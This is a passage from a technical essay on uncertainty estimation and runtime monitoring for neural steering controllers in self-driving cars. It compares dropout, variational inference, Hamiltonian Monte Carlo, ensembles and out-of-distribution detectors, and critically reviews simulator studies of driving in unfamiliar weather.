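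If all four networks assign a probability of 0.99 to left, both scores are close to zero even if the car should turn right, so they don't reveal the error. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) describes an experiment in which a network trained on handwritten digits is given pictures of clothing, and its predictions for some of them have very low entropy.

A developer who relies on mutual information can also mistake lack of knowledge for ambiguity. If all the sampled networks were trained on noise images, as Hein and colleagues propose, they all output (0.5, 0.5) on noise, and the mutual information is zero even though the images are completely unfamiliar. A developer who uses that training should monitor the predictive entropy instead.

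Neither measure accounts for the order of the steering intervals. If half the networks assign all their probability to 5 degrees and the other half to 5.25 degrees, the mutual information is 0.69, the same as if they were split between 25 degrees left and 25 degrees right. The variance of the commands, however, is 0.016 in the first case and 625 in the second.

The number of samples matters too. In their CARLA work, Michelmore and colleagues defined decision confidence as the probability that a sampled network's command lies within a chosen distance of the controller's decision. To estimate this probability to within θ, with a chance of at most γ of a larger error, they need

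$$T > \frac{1}{2\theta^2}\ln\frac{2}{\gamma}$$

Keeping the error to at most 0.1 with 95% confidence takes 185 samples, and keeping it to at most 0.05 takes 738. These sample sizes limit only the error from using a finite number of samples. If the samples come from a poor approximation of the posterior, drawing more of them does not remove the error from that approximation.

### Monte Carlo dropout

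Dropout is a training technique that sets a random share of a layer's values to zero at every step, so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally switch it off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, pass the same image through the network *T* times and use the spread of the outputs as the uncertainty estimate. A network that already uses dropout needs no retraining. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) showed that training with dropout amounts to approximate Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, a model that assigns probabilities to whole functions.

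The passes are independent, so they can run in parallel. Michelmore and colleagues copied each Udacity image 128 times and processed the copies as one batch, which kept up with the simulator's six frames a second on a desktop PC. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, measured 13.6 milliseconds per image for 32 passes and 46.9 for 128, using only a desktop machine's CPU. A controller that makes 20 decisions a second has 50 milliseconds for each, so 128 passes would use nearly all of that time.

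In *Spatial Uncertainty Sampling for End to End Control*, Amini, Soleimany and colleagues (2018) ran the method in real time on the onboard computer of a Toyota Prius. They dropped whole feature maps, the grids of values that a convolutional layer computes, because values within a map are often strongly correlated. They also used the variance to share the steering with a human, giving the human's command more weight as the variance rose.

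Their variance was higher on tight bends, which were rare in the training data. They took this as a sign that the network is less certain where it has less data. But tight bends also need larger steering commands. The two-feature controller shows why dropout variance tends to grow with the size of the signal, whether or not data is scarce.

Suppose dropout removes each feature with probability 0.05, both in training and while driving, and divides the surviving features by 0.95 to keep the average unchanged. Training on noon data then sets both weights to 0.487. On the noon input (1, 1), the mean output is 0.97 and the standard deviation is 0.16. A bend twice as sharp doubles both figures, however many such bends the training data contains. On the rainy input (1, 0), the mean output is 0.49, about half of what it should be, but the standard deviation falls to 0.11. The controller's uncertainty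 shrinks even though its error grows, because the missing shadow no longer contributes any random variation.

The developer also has to choose the dropout rate. A higher rate spreads the outputs more but makes the controller worse. Grewal and colleagues discarded networks with rates above 0.40 because those networks couldn't complete a lap.

### Mean-field variational inference

Mean-field variational inference gives every weight its own Gaussian distribution and assumes that the weights are independent of one another. Training adjusts the mean and variance of each Gaussian to maximise

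$$\sum_n \mathbb{E}_{q}\,[\log p(y_n \mid x_n, w)] - \text{KL}\,[\,q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\,]$$

where *q* is the combined distribution of all the weights. The sum rewards weights that reproduce the recorded steering. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far *q* has moved from the prior and acts as a penalty. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, made this kind of training work with ordinary backpropagation. At driving time, the computer draws *T* sets of weights from *q* and runs the network once with each.

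Storing a mean and a variance for every weight doubles the number of parameters, so PilotNet would have about half a million. That is manageable for a steering network, but according to *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025), early variational methods did not scale to larger networks. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) largely solved this problem with an optimiser called IVON, which trained networks such as GPT-2 with almost the same amount of computation as the standard optimiser, Adam.

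The independence assumption can do more harm than the added computation. In the two-feature example, the noon data fixes only the sum of the weights. If *w*₁ is higher than expected, *w*₂ must be lower by the same amount, so the two weights are strongly dependent. Independent Gaussians can keep the sum close to 1 only if both are very narrow.

Suppose the prior standard deviation is 1 and there are 100 noon images, with an average *x*₁² of 1 and steering noise of 0.1. On the rainy input (1, 0), the best mean-field approximation gives the same prediction as the exact posterior, 0.5, but its standard deviation is 0.01 instead of 0.71, so the correct answer, 1, is about 50 standard deviations away. More noon images would make the approximation's standard deviation even smaller.

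In the thesis *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, Miani (2026) warns that overly simple weight distributions may have little or no advantage over a single network. Miani proposes a Gaussian with variance 1 in the directions of weight space that leave the training predictions unchanged, and variance 0 in the others. In the two-feature example, this restores the standard deviation of 0.71. The variance of 1 is still an assumption, like the choice of *s* earlier.

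### Conditions between two familiar ones

A developer might record training data at noon and at night and expect the controller to be uncertain at dusk. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) proved that mean-field inference and Monte Carlo dropout can be unable to express this uncertainty in ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

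With dropout on the hidden layer, the variance of the output is a convex function of the input, so on a straight line between two inputs it never exceeds the larger of the variances at the ends. Mean-field inference has a weaker bound, which applies on certain lines, such as those through the origin. At points on these lines nearer the origin than both ends, the variance is at most the sum of the variances at the ends. If the standard deviation is 0.5 degrees at both ends, it can be at most 0.5 degrees in between with dropout and 0.71 degrees at such points with mean-field inference, however little data there is from the middle.

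Under dropout, each hidden unit contributes to the output variance an amount equal to the variance of its outgoing weight multiplied by the square of its output. The square of a ReLU output is convex in the input, and a sum of convex functions is convex, so the output variance is convex too. This proof depends on the outgoing weights being independent. Dependent weights could add negative terms, which would let the variance be higher between two inputs than at either one.

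Foong and colleagues compared the methods on a small dataset with two separate clusters of points. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave clearly higher uncertainty between the clusters than near the data, while the two approximations did not. The overconfidence therefore came from the approximations, not the Bayesian model. Networks with two hidden layers can in principle represent any pattern of variance, but in the experiments, training often still failed to find one with enough uncertainty between the clusters.

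### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo makes no assumption about the shape of the posterior. It treats the current weights as the position of a particle on a landscape where lower ground means higher posterior probability. The computer gives the particle a random push, simulates its motion in many small steps and takes its final position as a proposed new set of weights. An accept-or-reject test corrects for errors in the simulation, and the process repeats. If the process runs long enough, it produces samples from the true posterior.

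Every small step needs a gradient computed over the whole training set. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran the method on 512 of Google's TPU chips for a network that classifies small photographs. Each sample took 70,248 steps, and the full run needed as much computation as more than 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. They kept 720 samples, so a car using them all while driving would have to run 720 networks on every image. The paper presents the method as a research tool, not a practical one.

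Michelmore and colleagues made sampling practical in CARLA by fixing the early layers of their PilotNet and sampling only the weights of the last four. They used ten simulation steps per sample. But sampling the later layers can't reveal a difference between inputs that the fixed layers have removed, as in Kristiadi and colleagues' method.

### When exact averaging makes predictions worse

A better approximation of the posterior does not always make a network more robust. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) averaged the predictions of networks sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and compared the result with a single, conventionally trained network. The Bayesian average was more than five percentage points more accurate on ordinary photographs. On heavily pixelated ones, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the single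 network.

The cause is that the training data leaves some weights undetermined. Suppose a strip of pixels along the bottom of every noon image shows the car's black bonnet and always has the value zero. The weights on those pixels always multiply zero, so they have no effect on the training predictions and their posterior is the same as their prior. Each sampled network therefore has random weights there. When rain makes the bonnet reflect the sky, the pixels become bright and feed random signals into every sampled network. In a conventionally trained network, weight decay pushes the same weights to zero, so the network ignores the strip.

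Averaging over many samples does not cancel these signals, because the network is non-linear. If a hidden unit receives a random signal with mean zero and standard deviation *s*, a ReLU sets the negative half to zero and keeps the positive half, so the average output is about 0.4*s*. In a linear model the signals do cancel, which is why the exact Bayesian average for the two-feature controller was 0.5, the same as for a single network.

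The problem arises whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant throughout the training data. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, so a relation that holds in every small patch of every training image would cause the problem, but a single black strip would not. Random noise breaks such relations, and the Bayesian networks performed particularly poorly on noisy images.

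Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues propose a different prior for the first layer, called EmpCov:

$$p(w) = \mathcal{N}(0,\; \alpha\Sigma + \varepsilon I)$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small constant. In a direction where the training inputs never vary, the weights have a variance of only ε, so they stay near zero and a new signal in that direction has little effect. The prior made the networks considerably more robust in most tests, and often about as accurate as deep ensembles. On images with altered contrast, though, the Bayesian average still did worse than a single network.

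This remedy makes predictions steadier by removing uncertainty that a controller could have used to recognise unfamiliar conditions. In the two-feature example, *x*₁ − *x*₂ is always zero at noon, so the EmpCov prior allows almost no variation in that direction. With ε = 0.0001, the prediction in rain is still 0.5, but its standard deviation falls from 0.71 to 0.007.

### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately on the same data from different random starting weights. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed ensembles as a non-Bayesian way to estimate uncertainty, with each network outputting a full probability distribution. Grewal and colleagues used plain steering networks and took the variance across the networks' commands as the uncertainty. Although ensembles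 don't start from a prior, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues found that ensemble predictions were closer to those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo than mean-field predictions were.

Most of an ensemble's computation is in training, which the developer has to repeat for every member. Grewal and colleagues found that running the trained networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image for five networks and 17.7 for 50. Each network took roughly as long as one dropout pass, so ensembles are faster mainly because they use fewer samples. The 50 networks needed 1.37 gigabytes of memory, compared with 635 megabytes for dropout.

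A small ensemble gives a rough estimate of the spread in its networks' outputs. If the outputs follow a Gaussian distribution, the standard deviation estimated from five networks is typically off by about 35%, and from 50 networks by about 10%. Adding networks reduces this error but doesn't help when they have all learned the same shortcut, as the copies that started near zero did.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues explain why ensembles avoid the problem with exact averaging. Each member is a conventionally trained network, in which weight decay pushes the weights that the training data don't determine towards zero. This makes the average more robust but reduces disagreement between members.

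### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and then tries to rebuild the image from it. SelfOracle, a monitoring tool that Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019) describe in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, trains an autoencoder on images from normal driving. While the car drives, the tool compares each camera image *x* with its reconstruction *x*′ and computes the mean squared difference:

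$$d(x, x') = \frac{1}{WHC}\sum_{i,j,c} (x_{ijc} - x'_{ijc})^2$$

*W* and *H* are the image's width and height in pixels, and *C* is the number of colour channels. SelfOracle then fits a gamma distribution to the errors from normal driving and uses it to set an alarm threshold. Some versions predict the current image from the preceding ones instead of compressing it.

The method needs no access to the controller's weights and works with any architecture. Grewal and colleagues found that it took 12.8 milliseconds per image, about the same as 32 dropout passes, but used 27.6 gigabytes of memory. Its main assumption is that the autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar images badly. This may not be true for a road under smooth, even snow, because the image has little detail to reconstruct.

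Averaging the error over the whole image can also hide a small but important change. If an unfamiliar object covers 1% of the pixels and the error there is ten times the usual value, the score rises by only 9%. Conversely, a strange advertisement beside the road can raise the score without affecting the steering, because the autoencoder has no information about which parts of the image the controller uses.

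### Density models

A density model learns a probability density *p*(*x*) over the input images. In principle, an image with a low density is unlike the training data, so the controller's command for that image should not be relied on. The method needs a second network and at least one extra pass per image.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that density can fail completely as a test for unfamiliar inputs. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. The house numbers averaged 2.389 bits per dimension and new photographs of animals and vehicles averaged 3.464, where a lower figure means a higher density. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the model scored the unfamiliar images better by about 3,300 bits per image. Two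 other kinds of density model showed the same pattern, and averaging five Glow models didn't help.

Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to the spread of the pixel values. The two sets of images have similar average pixel values, but the values in the house-number images vary less. In a model that treats every pixel as an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, images whose pixels have mean 0 and variance *v* have an average log density (1 − *v*)/2 per pixel higher than that of the training images. With *v* = 0.5 and 1,000 pixels, the difference is 250. A uniformly grey image has the highest density of all, even though the training data contain nothing like it.

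Their derivation relies on an approximation and applies to a simplified version of Glow, but an experiment supports it, since the densities rose when they made images greyer. Fog also reduces contrast, so a density model trained on images taken at clear noon might assign higher densities to images of a foggy road than to its own training images. An alarm could react to unusually high densities as well as low ones, but it would still miss unfamiliar images with typical densities.

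### Distance in feature space

Instead of modelling pixels, a monitor can use the features φ(*x*) that the controller computes in one of its later layers. The developer records the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of these features over the training images. The score of a new image is its Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the mean relative to the usual variation in each direction:

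$$D(x) = \sqrt{(\phi(x)-\mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (\phi(x)-\mu)}$$

This method takes a single pass through the controller and a few thousand multiplications for a layer with 50 features. It assumes that the training features have a roughly Gaussian distribution.

In the two-feature example, the method flags the rainy input, which agreement between networks failed to do. Suppose the noon features have mean 0 and variance 1, and the developer adds 0.01 to the diagonal of Σ so that it can be inverted. The noon input (1, 1) then has a distance of 1.0 and the rainy input (1, 0) a distance of 7.1, because the two features never differed in training. However, the distance measures only how unusual the features are, so it would be just as large for a controller that ignored the shadow and steered correctly in the rain.

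The method fails when the network maps new inputs and training inputs to the same features. Training can lead to this, because discarding details that don't affect the recorded commands doesn't increase the training error. If a network trained at noon discards the colour and texture of the road surface, snow and asphalt may produce the same features, and the distance will be small for both. The command may still be wrong, for example because the car needs to slow down on snow. Features from an earlier layer preserve more detail, but they also vary with more differences that don't matter.

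### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses only the controller's errors, so a developer can add it to any network. The developer sets aside some recorded images not used in training, computes the absolute steering error on each and sorts the errors. With 999 images and a target coverage of 90%, the developer takes the 900th smallest error, say 1.2 degrees. The controller then reports each command plus or minus 1.2 degrees, which adds almost no computation while driving.

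The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new image is exchangeable with the 999 others, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 images is equally probable, then its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so the chance that it ranks among the lowest 900 is at least 90%. The argument doesn't require the network to be accurate or its errors to be Gaussian.

A change of weather breaks exchangeability. If all the recordings were made at noon in clear weather and the car drives into rain, the new errors may be far larger than the old ones, but the interval stays at 1.2 degrees. Successive frames from a single drive aren't exchangeable either, since each closely resembles the one before.

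The guarantee is also an average over all images. If 5% of the images are rainy, both in the recordings and during driving, the intervals could miss the correct command on every rainy image and still contain it 90% of the time overall. Developers can make the intervals vary in width by scaling the errors with an uncertainty score, such as the variance of an ensemble. The intervals then widen in rain only if the score is higher there.

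Another version weights the recorded errors by the density ratio *r*(*x*). If the ratio is known, this restores the guarantee under covariate shift. Like reweighted training, it does not help if the recordings contain no examples of the new condition.

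## What happened when controllers trained at clear noon drove in other weather?

In 2019, Michelmore and colleagues trained three Bayesian versions of PilotNet in the CARLA simulator, using only images from clear noon, and then had them drive in other weather. One version sampled its networks with Monte Carlo dropout, one with mean-field variational inference and one with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

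The team presented the study at the International Conference on Robotics and Automation in 2020. *On the Role of Explainability and Uncertainty in Ensuring Safety of AI* (Falconmore, 2022), the first author's doctoral thesis, written under a later name, gives a fuller account, with a separate result for each kind of weather.

### The controllers and their training data

Each controller received images from a single camera at the front of the car. Software converted them to greyscale and shrank them to 64 by 48 pixels, leaving 3,072 brightness values per image. Without colour, a controller has to find the lane from differences in brightness, which a wet road changes.

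The controller output only a steering command. CARLA records steering as a number from −1 to 1, which Falconmore equates with a range from 90 degrees left to 90 degrees right, and the team grouped these numbers into intervals of 0.1. Each interval covers 9 degrees on that scale, so choosing even the neighbouring interval by mistake is a large error. The controller steered by the interval with the highest probability.

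The recordings came from three scenes: a right turn at a roundabout, a straight road with a stationary vehicle on it, and a straight road without one. CARLA's autopilot drove the roundabout, and a human drove the road with the stationary vehicle. According to both the thesis and the 2019 paper, all of the training data was recorded at clear noon, although the thesis also mentions recordings made in several kinds of weather and light.

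CARLA's weather settings change how a scene looks but not how well the tyres grip. The correct steering on the roundabout was therefore the same in rain as at noon, which makes this a case of covariate shift.

Only the last layers of each network were Bayesian. The variational controller took its fixed layers (the convolutional layers and the first fully connected layer) from the dropout network. The two controllers therefore computed the same features from any given image and differed only in how their last layers processed them.

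### Two measures of safety and confidence

Michelmore and colleagues defined one measure for the car's behaviour over a whole drive and another for the network's certainty about a single image. Probabilistic safety is the chance that the car stays within a safe region *X* at every step of a drive:

$$\eta_1 = P(\omega(k) \in X \ \text{for all}\ k \in [0, T])$$

Here ω(*k*) is the state of the car and its surroundings at step *k*, and *T* is the length of the drive. The developer chooses *X*, which on a single-lane road could be the lane. If the state is outside *X* at any step, the whole drive counts as unsafe, even if the car recovers.

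The measure for a single image is the decision confidence described earlier, which in symbols is

$$\eta_2 = P(\,|f^{w}(o) - \pi(o)| \le \varepsilon\,)$$

In this formula, *o* is the camera image, π(*o*) is the controller's decision, *f*ʷ(*o*) is the command from a network with sampled weights *w*, and ε is the chosen distance. Suppose half the sampled networks steer left around an obstacle and half steer right. The decision confidence is 0.5 if the controller goes left, but 0 if it averages their commands and heads straight for the obstacle, because no sampled network chose that command.

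A high η₂ doesn't imply a high η₁. Sampled networks can agree on a wrong command, as the copies of the two-feature controller did when they started near zero.

The team estimated probabilistic safety by simulating many drives and counting the safe ones. The sample-size formula given earlier for decision confidence applies here too. It comes from the Chernoff bound, under which the chance that a proportion from *n* independent drives is off by more than θ is at most 2*e*^(−2*n*θ²). Setting this bound equal to γ and solving for *n* gives the formula. Each safety figure therefore needed 738 drives to be within 0.05 of the true value with 95% confidence.

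The bound has to hold whatever the true safety is, so it requires many drives. If the true safety is 0.9, the usual normal approximation for a proportion requires only 139. But with the bound, the developer knows the number of drives in advance and can run them all in parallel.

The paper calls γ the "confidence", but γ is the permitted chance of exceeding the error bound, so 95% confidence means γ = 0.05. Falconmore states that an error of 0.01 with confidence 0.99 takes 3,516 samples, but that is the result for γ = 0.99. With γ = 0.01, 26,492 samples are needed.

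The published safety figures have a margin of ±0.05, but the paper doesn't give the number of drives behind them. The thesis reports 273 drives for one test of the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo controller, with a margin of 7.5 percentage points. The bound supports that margin with about 91% confidence, and 95% would have taken 328 drives. These margins cover only the variation between repeated drives. Using a different roundabout, or retraining the same network from different starting weights, could change a result by more than the margin.

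### The roundabout

The car started about 10 metres before the roundabout and had to take the first exit. The team drew boundaries along the route and counted a drive as unsafe if the car crossed them. Falconmore reports these safety probabilities:

| Controller | Clear | Afternoon | Rain | Reported overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational inference | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.766 |
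| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.58 |

The dropout controller was the only one with a perfect score in its training weather, but it failed about a quarter of its drives in the dimmer afternoon light and never completed the turn safely in the rain. The other two controllers scored lower in the training weather, but their scores fell much less.

The 2019 paper didn't print the zero. It reported that the dropout controller's overall safety was 0.87 before counting rain and 0.58 with rain included. Those two numbers nearly give the result away. If *r* is the share of rainy drives in the total and *s* is the safety in rain, then

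$$0.58 = 0.87\,(1 - r) + s\,r$$

Since *s* can't be negative, *r* has to be at least (0.87 − 0.58)/0.87, which is one third. At exactly one third, *s* is zero. If half the drives had been rainy, *s* would have been 0.29. The figures in the thesis settle the matter, because the plain average of 1.00, 0.74 and 0.00 is 0.58. (For Hamiltonian Monte Carlo the plain average is 0.757, slightly below the reported 0.766.)

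An overall score of this kind depends as much on the experimenter's choice of weather as on the controller. In a place where every drive is either at clear noon or in the rain, the dropout controller is safer than the variational one only if rain makes up less than about 6% of drives. A developer who tested only at clear noon would have picked the dropout controller.

None of these controllers was close to roadworthy. Even in its training weather, the variational controller failed about one turn in 17. If failures are independent, it would complete ten such turns in a row 54% of the time.

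The safety measure also counts any failure as one unsafe drive, regardless of severity. When the variational controller failed, it mostly drifted into the centre lane of the roundabout, whereas the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo controller hit the kerb and side wall. Falconmore describes the first kind of failure as arguably safer.

### Possible reasons for the failure in rain

The dropout controller's trouble in the rain probably arose in its last layers, which fits the earlier account of underspecification. The variational controller used features from the dropout network's fixed layers and still completed 88% of its turns safely in the rain, so those features must have kept most of the information needed for steering. The fixed layers had processed only noon images before, but their inability to read rainy ones is unlikely to be the full explanation.

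I would not read the table as a ranking of the three Bayesian methods, though.

The study reports one controller per method, and the methods also differed in their training procedures. A dropout network with different starting weights might have done better or worse in the rain. The team also didn't test an ordinary PilotNet with fixed weights, so the results don't show whether averaging over sampled networks made driving in the rain safer.

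Michelmore and colleagues attribute Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's low scores to its wide variance, which caused more drives to leave the boundaries. Falconmore also describes it as the hardest method to train, requiring many hours of adjusting its settings, but credits it with the best uncertainty information of the three. Its score of 0.83 at clear noon may reflect the difficulty of training it more than the method itself.

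The 2019 paper suggests that retraining the dropout controller in all weathers would probably give it a perfect score everywhere, but the team didn't try this. The guess is reasonable because the correct steering doesn't change with the weather, and NVIDIA's team fixed a similar problem in Las Vegas with quick retraining. But a network handling several appearances could lose some accuracy on each, and the fixed early layers might need retraining too. A perfect score would also cover only the weathers in the new training set, leaving snow and fog untested.

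More modestly, the paper proposes using the safety figures to decide which conditions to record next. For the dropout controller, a developer would record rain first and afternoon light second. A safety test on the scale of the roundabout took about an hour and a half on a single desktop graphics card, so the developer could repeat it after each round of recording.

### Was the controller confident as it failed?

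The roundabout results include the share of safe drives in each weather, but not the dropout controller's decision confidence or mutual information in the rain, so they don't show whether a monitor could have caught its failures. The sampled networks may have all predicted the same wrong steering, which a monitor would have missed. Or their predictions may have varied widely while the controller steered by the most probable interval and left the road, which a monitor could have caught.

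Falconmore maps uncertainty along a turn in five conditions: clear noon, cloudy noon, wet noon, heavy rain and wet sunset. Uncertainty was higher in all five as the car approached the decision about how to enter the roundabout than in the middle of the manoeuvre. These maps are for the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo controller, which coped with rain fairly well. The thesis doesn't report whether uncertainty was higher overall in the wet conditions.

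If uncertainty rises before every junction, whatever the weather, a monitor with a threshold low enough to detect rain may also trigger at ordinary junctions on a clear day.

Falconmore suggests that Monte Carlo dropout underestimates uncertainty and is therefore a poor basis for avoiding collisions in real time. Other researchers had reported the same tendency. It makes a confident failure in the rain plausible but doesn't show that one occurred. Rain did much less harm to some other controllers in later tests, so the zero shouldn't be generalized to all controllers.

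### Warnings before an obstacle

A separate experiment tested whether uncertainty could prevent a crash. The team placed a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead of the car on a single road and trained three controllers on safe human driving in that scene. All three avoided the obstacle every time in the familiar location and clear weather. They did much worse outside those conditions, with overall safety figures of 0.465, 0.4125 and 0.200. The variational controller's safety was 0.00 in an unfamiliar location.

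The team first let the controllers drive without any warning system and recorded how their uncertainty changed on the way to the obstacle. For the variational controller, mutual information rose sharply as the car got close. Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018) had already found mutual information a promising sign of a coming crash. The team then chose thresholds for three levels of warning:

| Reading | Response |
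|---|---|
| Decision confidence below 0.6 | Brake safely and tell the operator to take over |
| Decision confidence from 0.6 to just under 0.7 | Slow down and alert the operator |
| Decision confidence of 0.7 or more, but mutual information above 0.45 | Slow down |

The last row covers milder disagreement. Suppose 80% of the sampled networks put all their probability on one steering interval and the other 20% put all of theirs on a distant one. Decision confidence is 0.8, which triggers neither of the stronger warnings, but mutual information is 0.50 (with natural logarithms), so the car slows down. At a split of 90% to 10%, mutual information is 0.33 and the car continues as normal.

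The two confidence thresholds are only 0.1 apart, so they could easily be confused if the estimate is rough. Keeping the error within 0.05 would again take 738 samples, this time for every image. Keeping the early layers fixed reduces the computation, because the computer runs them once per image and repeats only the small last layers. Falconmore puts the added time at microseconds.

With the warnings on, the variational controller's safety in the unfamiliar location rose from 0.00 to 0.90 (both ±0.05). To check that the car wasn't avoiding the obstacle just by braking at everything, the team repeated the test in the familiar location, where safety stayed at 1.00 and the car never stopped to hand over to the operator.

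This is a large effect, and the control test rules out the most trivial explanation for it. However, the team reports no drives on an unfamiliar road without an obstacle, so the system may have been reacting partly to the new surroundings. A car that stopped on every new road would be of little use, but it would score well in both reported tests. The team also set the thresholds by watching the controllers approach an obstacle, and the paper doesn't describe testing those thresholds at another location set aside from the start.

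Falconmore reports that the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo controller's warnings began about 20 metres before the collision and were most frequent at about 17 metres, both at clear noon and at a rainy sunset. Whether that is early enough depends on speed and grip. A car travelling at 50 km/h stops in about 14 metres if it brakes at 7 m/s², but needs about 24 metres at 4 m/s², which is plausible on a slippery road.

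The improvement from 0.00 to 0.90 was at an unfamiliar location, according to the labels in the thesis. The 2019 paper describes it as an improvement in "unknown conditions", which could suggest new weather. The team didn't report running the dropout controller on the rainy roundabout with the warnings switched on, which would have directly tested whether the warnings could catch the worst failure in the study.

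## Can uncertainty scores warn that conditions are unfamiliar?

A runtime monitor tracks a controller during driving and raises an alarm when a score passes a threshold. The warning system that stopped cars before they reached a stationary vehicle was a runtime monitor, but its test covered only one kind of hazard. Other studies have tested monitors in snow, fog and darkness, on unfamiliar road layouts and on robot arms. A monitor's measured performance in these studies depends heavily on what the researchers counted as a correct alarm.

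### Scoring a detector

Suppose a test contains 900 ordinary moments and 100 pre-crash moments, which are moments shortly before a crash. A monitor raises an alarm at 80 of the pre-crash moments and 90 of the ordinary ones. Its true positive rate, also called recall, is 80%. Its false positive rate is 90/900, or 10%. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 80/170, or 47%. Precision depends on how common pre-crash moments are. With 9,000 ordinary moments and the same two rates, it falls to 80/980, or 8%. In real driving, the ratio of ordinary to pre-crash moments is far higher still.

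Lowering the threshold catches more crashes but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous moment has a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. If two dangerous moments score 5 and 3 and two ordinary ones score 4 and 1, the dangerous moment scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the area is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The area includes thresholds that would raise far too many false alarms for a car, so two monitors with the same area can perform very differently in practice.

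Developers usually have many hours of recorded normal driving and few crashes, so they often set the threshold from normal driving alone. They choose an acceptable false alarm rate and set the threshold at the score that normal driving exceeds at that rate. For a monitor that makes one decision a second, a 1% rate means a false alarm about every 100 seconds, and a 0.1% rate means one about every 17 minutes. The chosen rate holds only for driving that resembles the recordings, and it doesn't show how many failures the monitor will catch.

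An alarm also has to come early enough to allow a response. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels about 40 metres during a three-second warning, compared with only 13 metres during a one-second warning.

### An unusual input, a wrong output and a coming crash

*Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (McAllister, Kahn and colleagues, 2018) discusses a robot that has trained under white ceilings and then encounters a black one. The image is unlike anything in its training data, but the ceiling's colour doesn't affect where the robot can drive. An alarm here would be correct for a monitor meant to detect unusual inputs, but false for one meant to predict collisions.

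Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a different task from predicting wrong outputs or crashes. A network that learned to drive at noon can misjudge a sharp bend at noon, even when the image resembles its training images. A wrong command doesn't always cause a crash, since the next command may correct the car's course, and a crash can follow correct commands if another driver runs a red light.

Of the scores described earlier, reconstruction error, density and feature distance measure how unusual an input is, while disagreement between networks is meant to reveal wrong outputs. None of these scores accounts for whether the car has room to recover.

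McAllister and colleagues tried to connect the first two targets. Their method uses a generative model to replace an unfamiliar image with several plausible images from the training distribution, then runs the controller's prediction network on each one. If the unfamiliar feature is a black ceiling, the substitutes should all show the same walls and obstacles, so the predictions agree and the uncertainty stays low. If something unfamiliar hides the floor, the substitutes show different things in that area, and the predictions vary more.

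### Crashes in a familiar simulator

In 2018, Michelmore and colleagues tested the second and third targets in the Udacity simulator with two dropout networks, a regression network and the 200-interval classifier described earlier. To find wrong outputs, they drew a straight line in the predicted direction on each of 200 camera images, covering roughly three seconds of travel, and labelled the prediction unsafe if the line left the road.

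Mutual information from the classification network separated safe from unsafe predictions with an area under the curve of 0.77, while variance from the regression network reached only 0.64. Each network made its own mistakes, so the gap may reflect differences between the networks as well as the measures. The labels are also questionable on tight bends, where a straight line three seconds long can leave the road even if the steering is right for that instant. The score may therefore have partly been detecting bends.

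The team let the car drive until it crashed, then checked the uncertainty score from a few seconds before the crash. The score from three seconds before gave the best result. The chosen threshold caught 73% of crashes, with a false positive rate of 28%.

If 28% of ordinary frames exceed the threshold, an unsmoothed monitor at the simulator's six frames a second raises about 1.7 false alarms a second, or 100 a minute. If one frame in 1,000 comes three seconds before a crash, only about one alarm in 400 is correct. If frames were independent, requiring three consecutive frames above the threshold would cut the false positive rate to 2%, but it would also cut the detection rate to 39%. Both rates would fall less in practice, because neighbouring frames look much alike.

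The high false alarm rate also makes the long warning times less convincing. In the first five crashes, the score first passed the threshold between 3.5 and 7.5 seconds before impact. But the score also passes that threshold in more than a quarter of frames during ordinary driving, so it would probably cross it at some point in the last few seconds before a crash even without any real warning signal.

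Neither test changed the weather. The score partly predicted the classification network's crashes, which happened up to once a lap in the conditions it had trained in. The study is sound early evidence that dropout scores contain some information about a controller's mistakes, but it doesn't show whether the score would rise in rain.

### From sun to snow and darkness

Grewal and colleagues came much closer to that question in 2024. They trained copies of DAVE-2 on more than 32,000 images of sunny driving in the Udacity simulator and tested several monitors on recordings that contained 265 failures, in which the car left the track. The recordings fall into three groups:

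- 21 laps in extreme conditions: night, rain, snow and fog, and combinations such as snow at night
- 30 laps in milder rain, fog or snow, without the large changes in brightness
- laps in sunshine by networks with deliberate training faults

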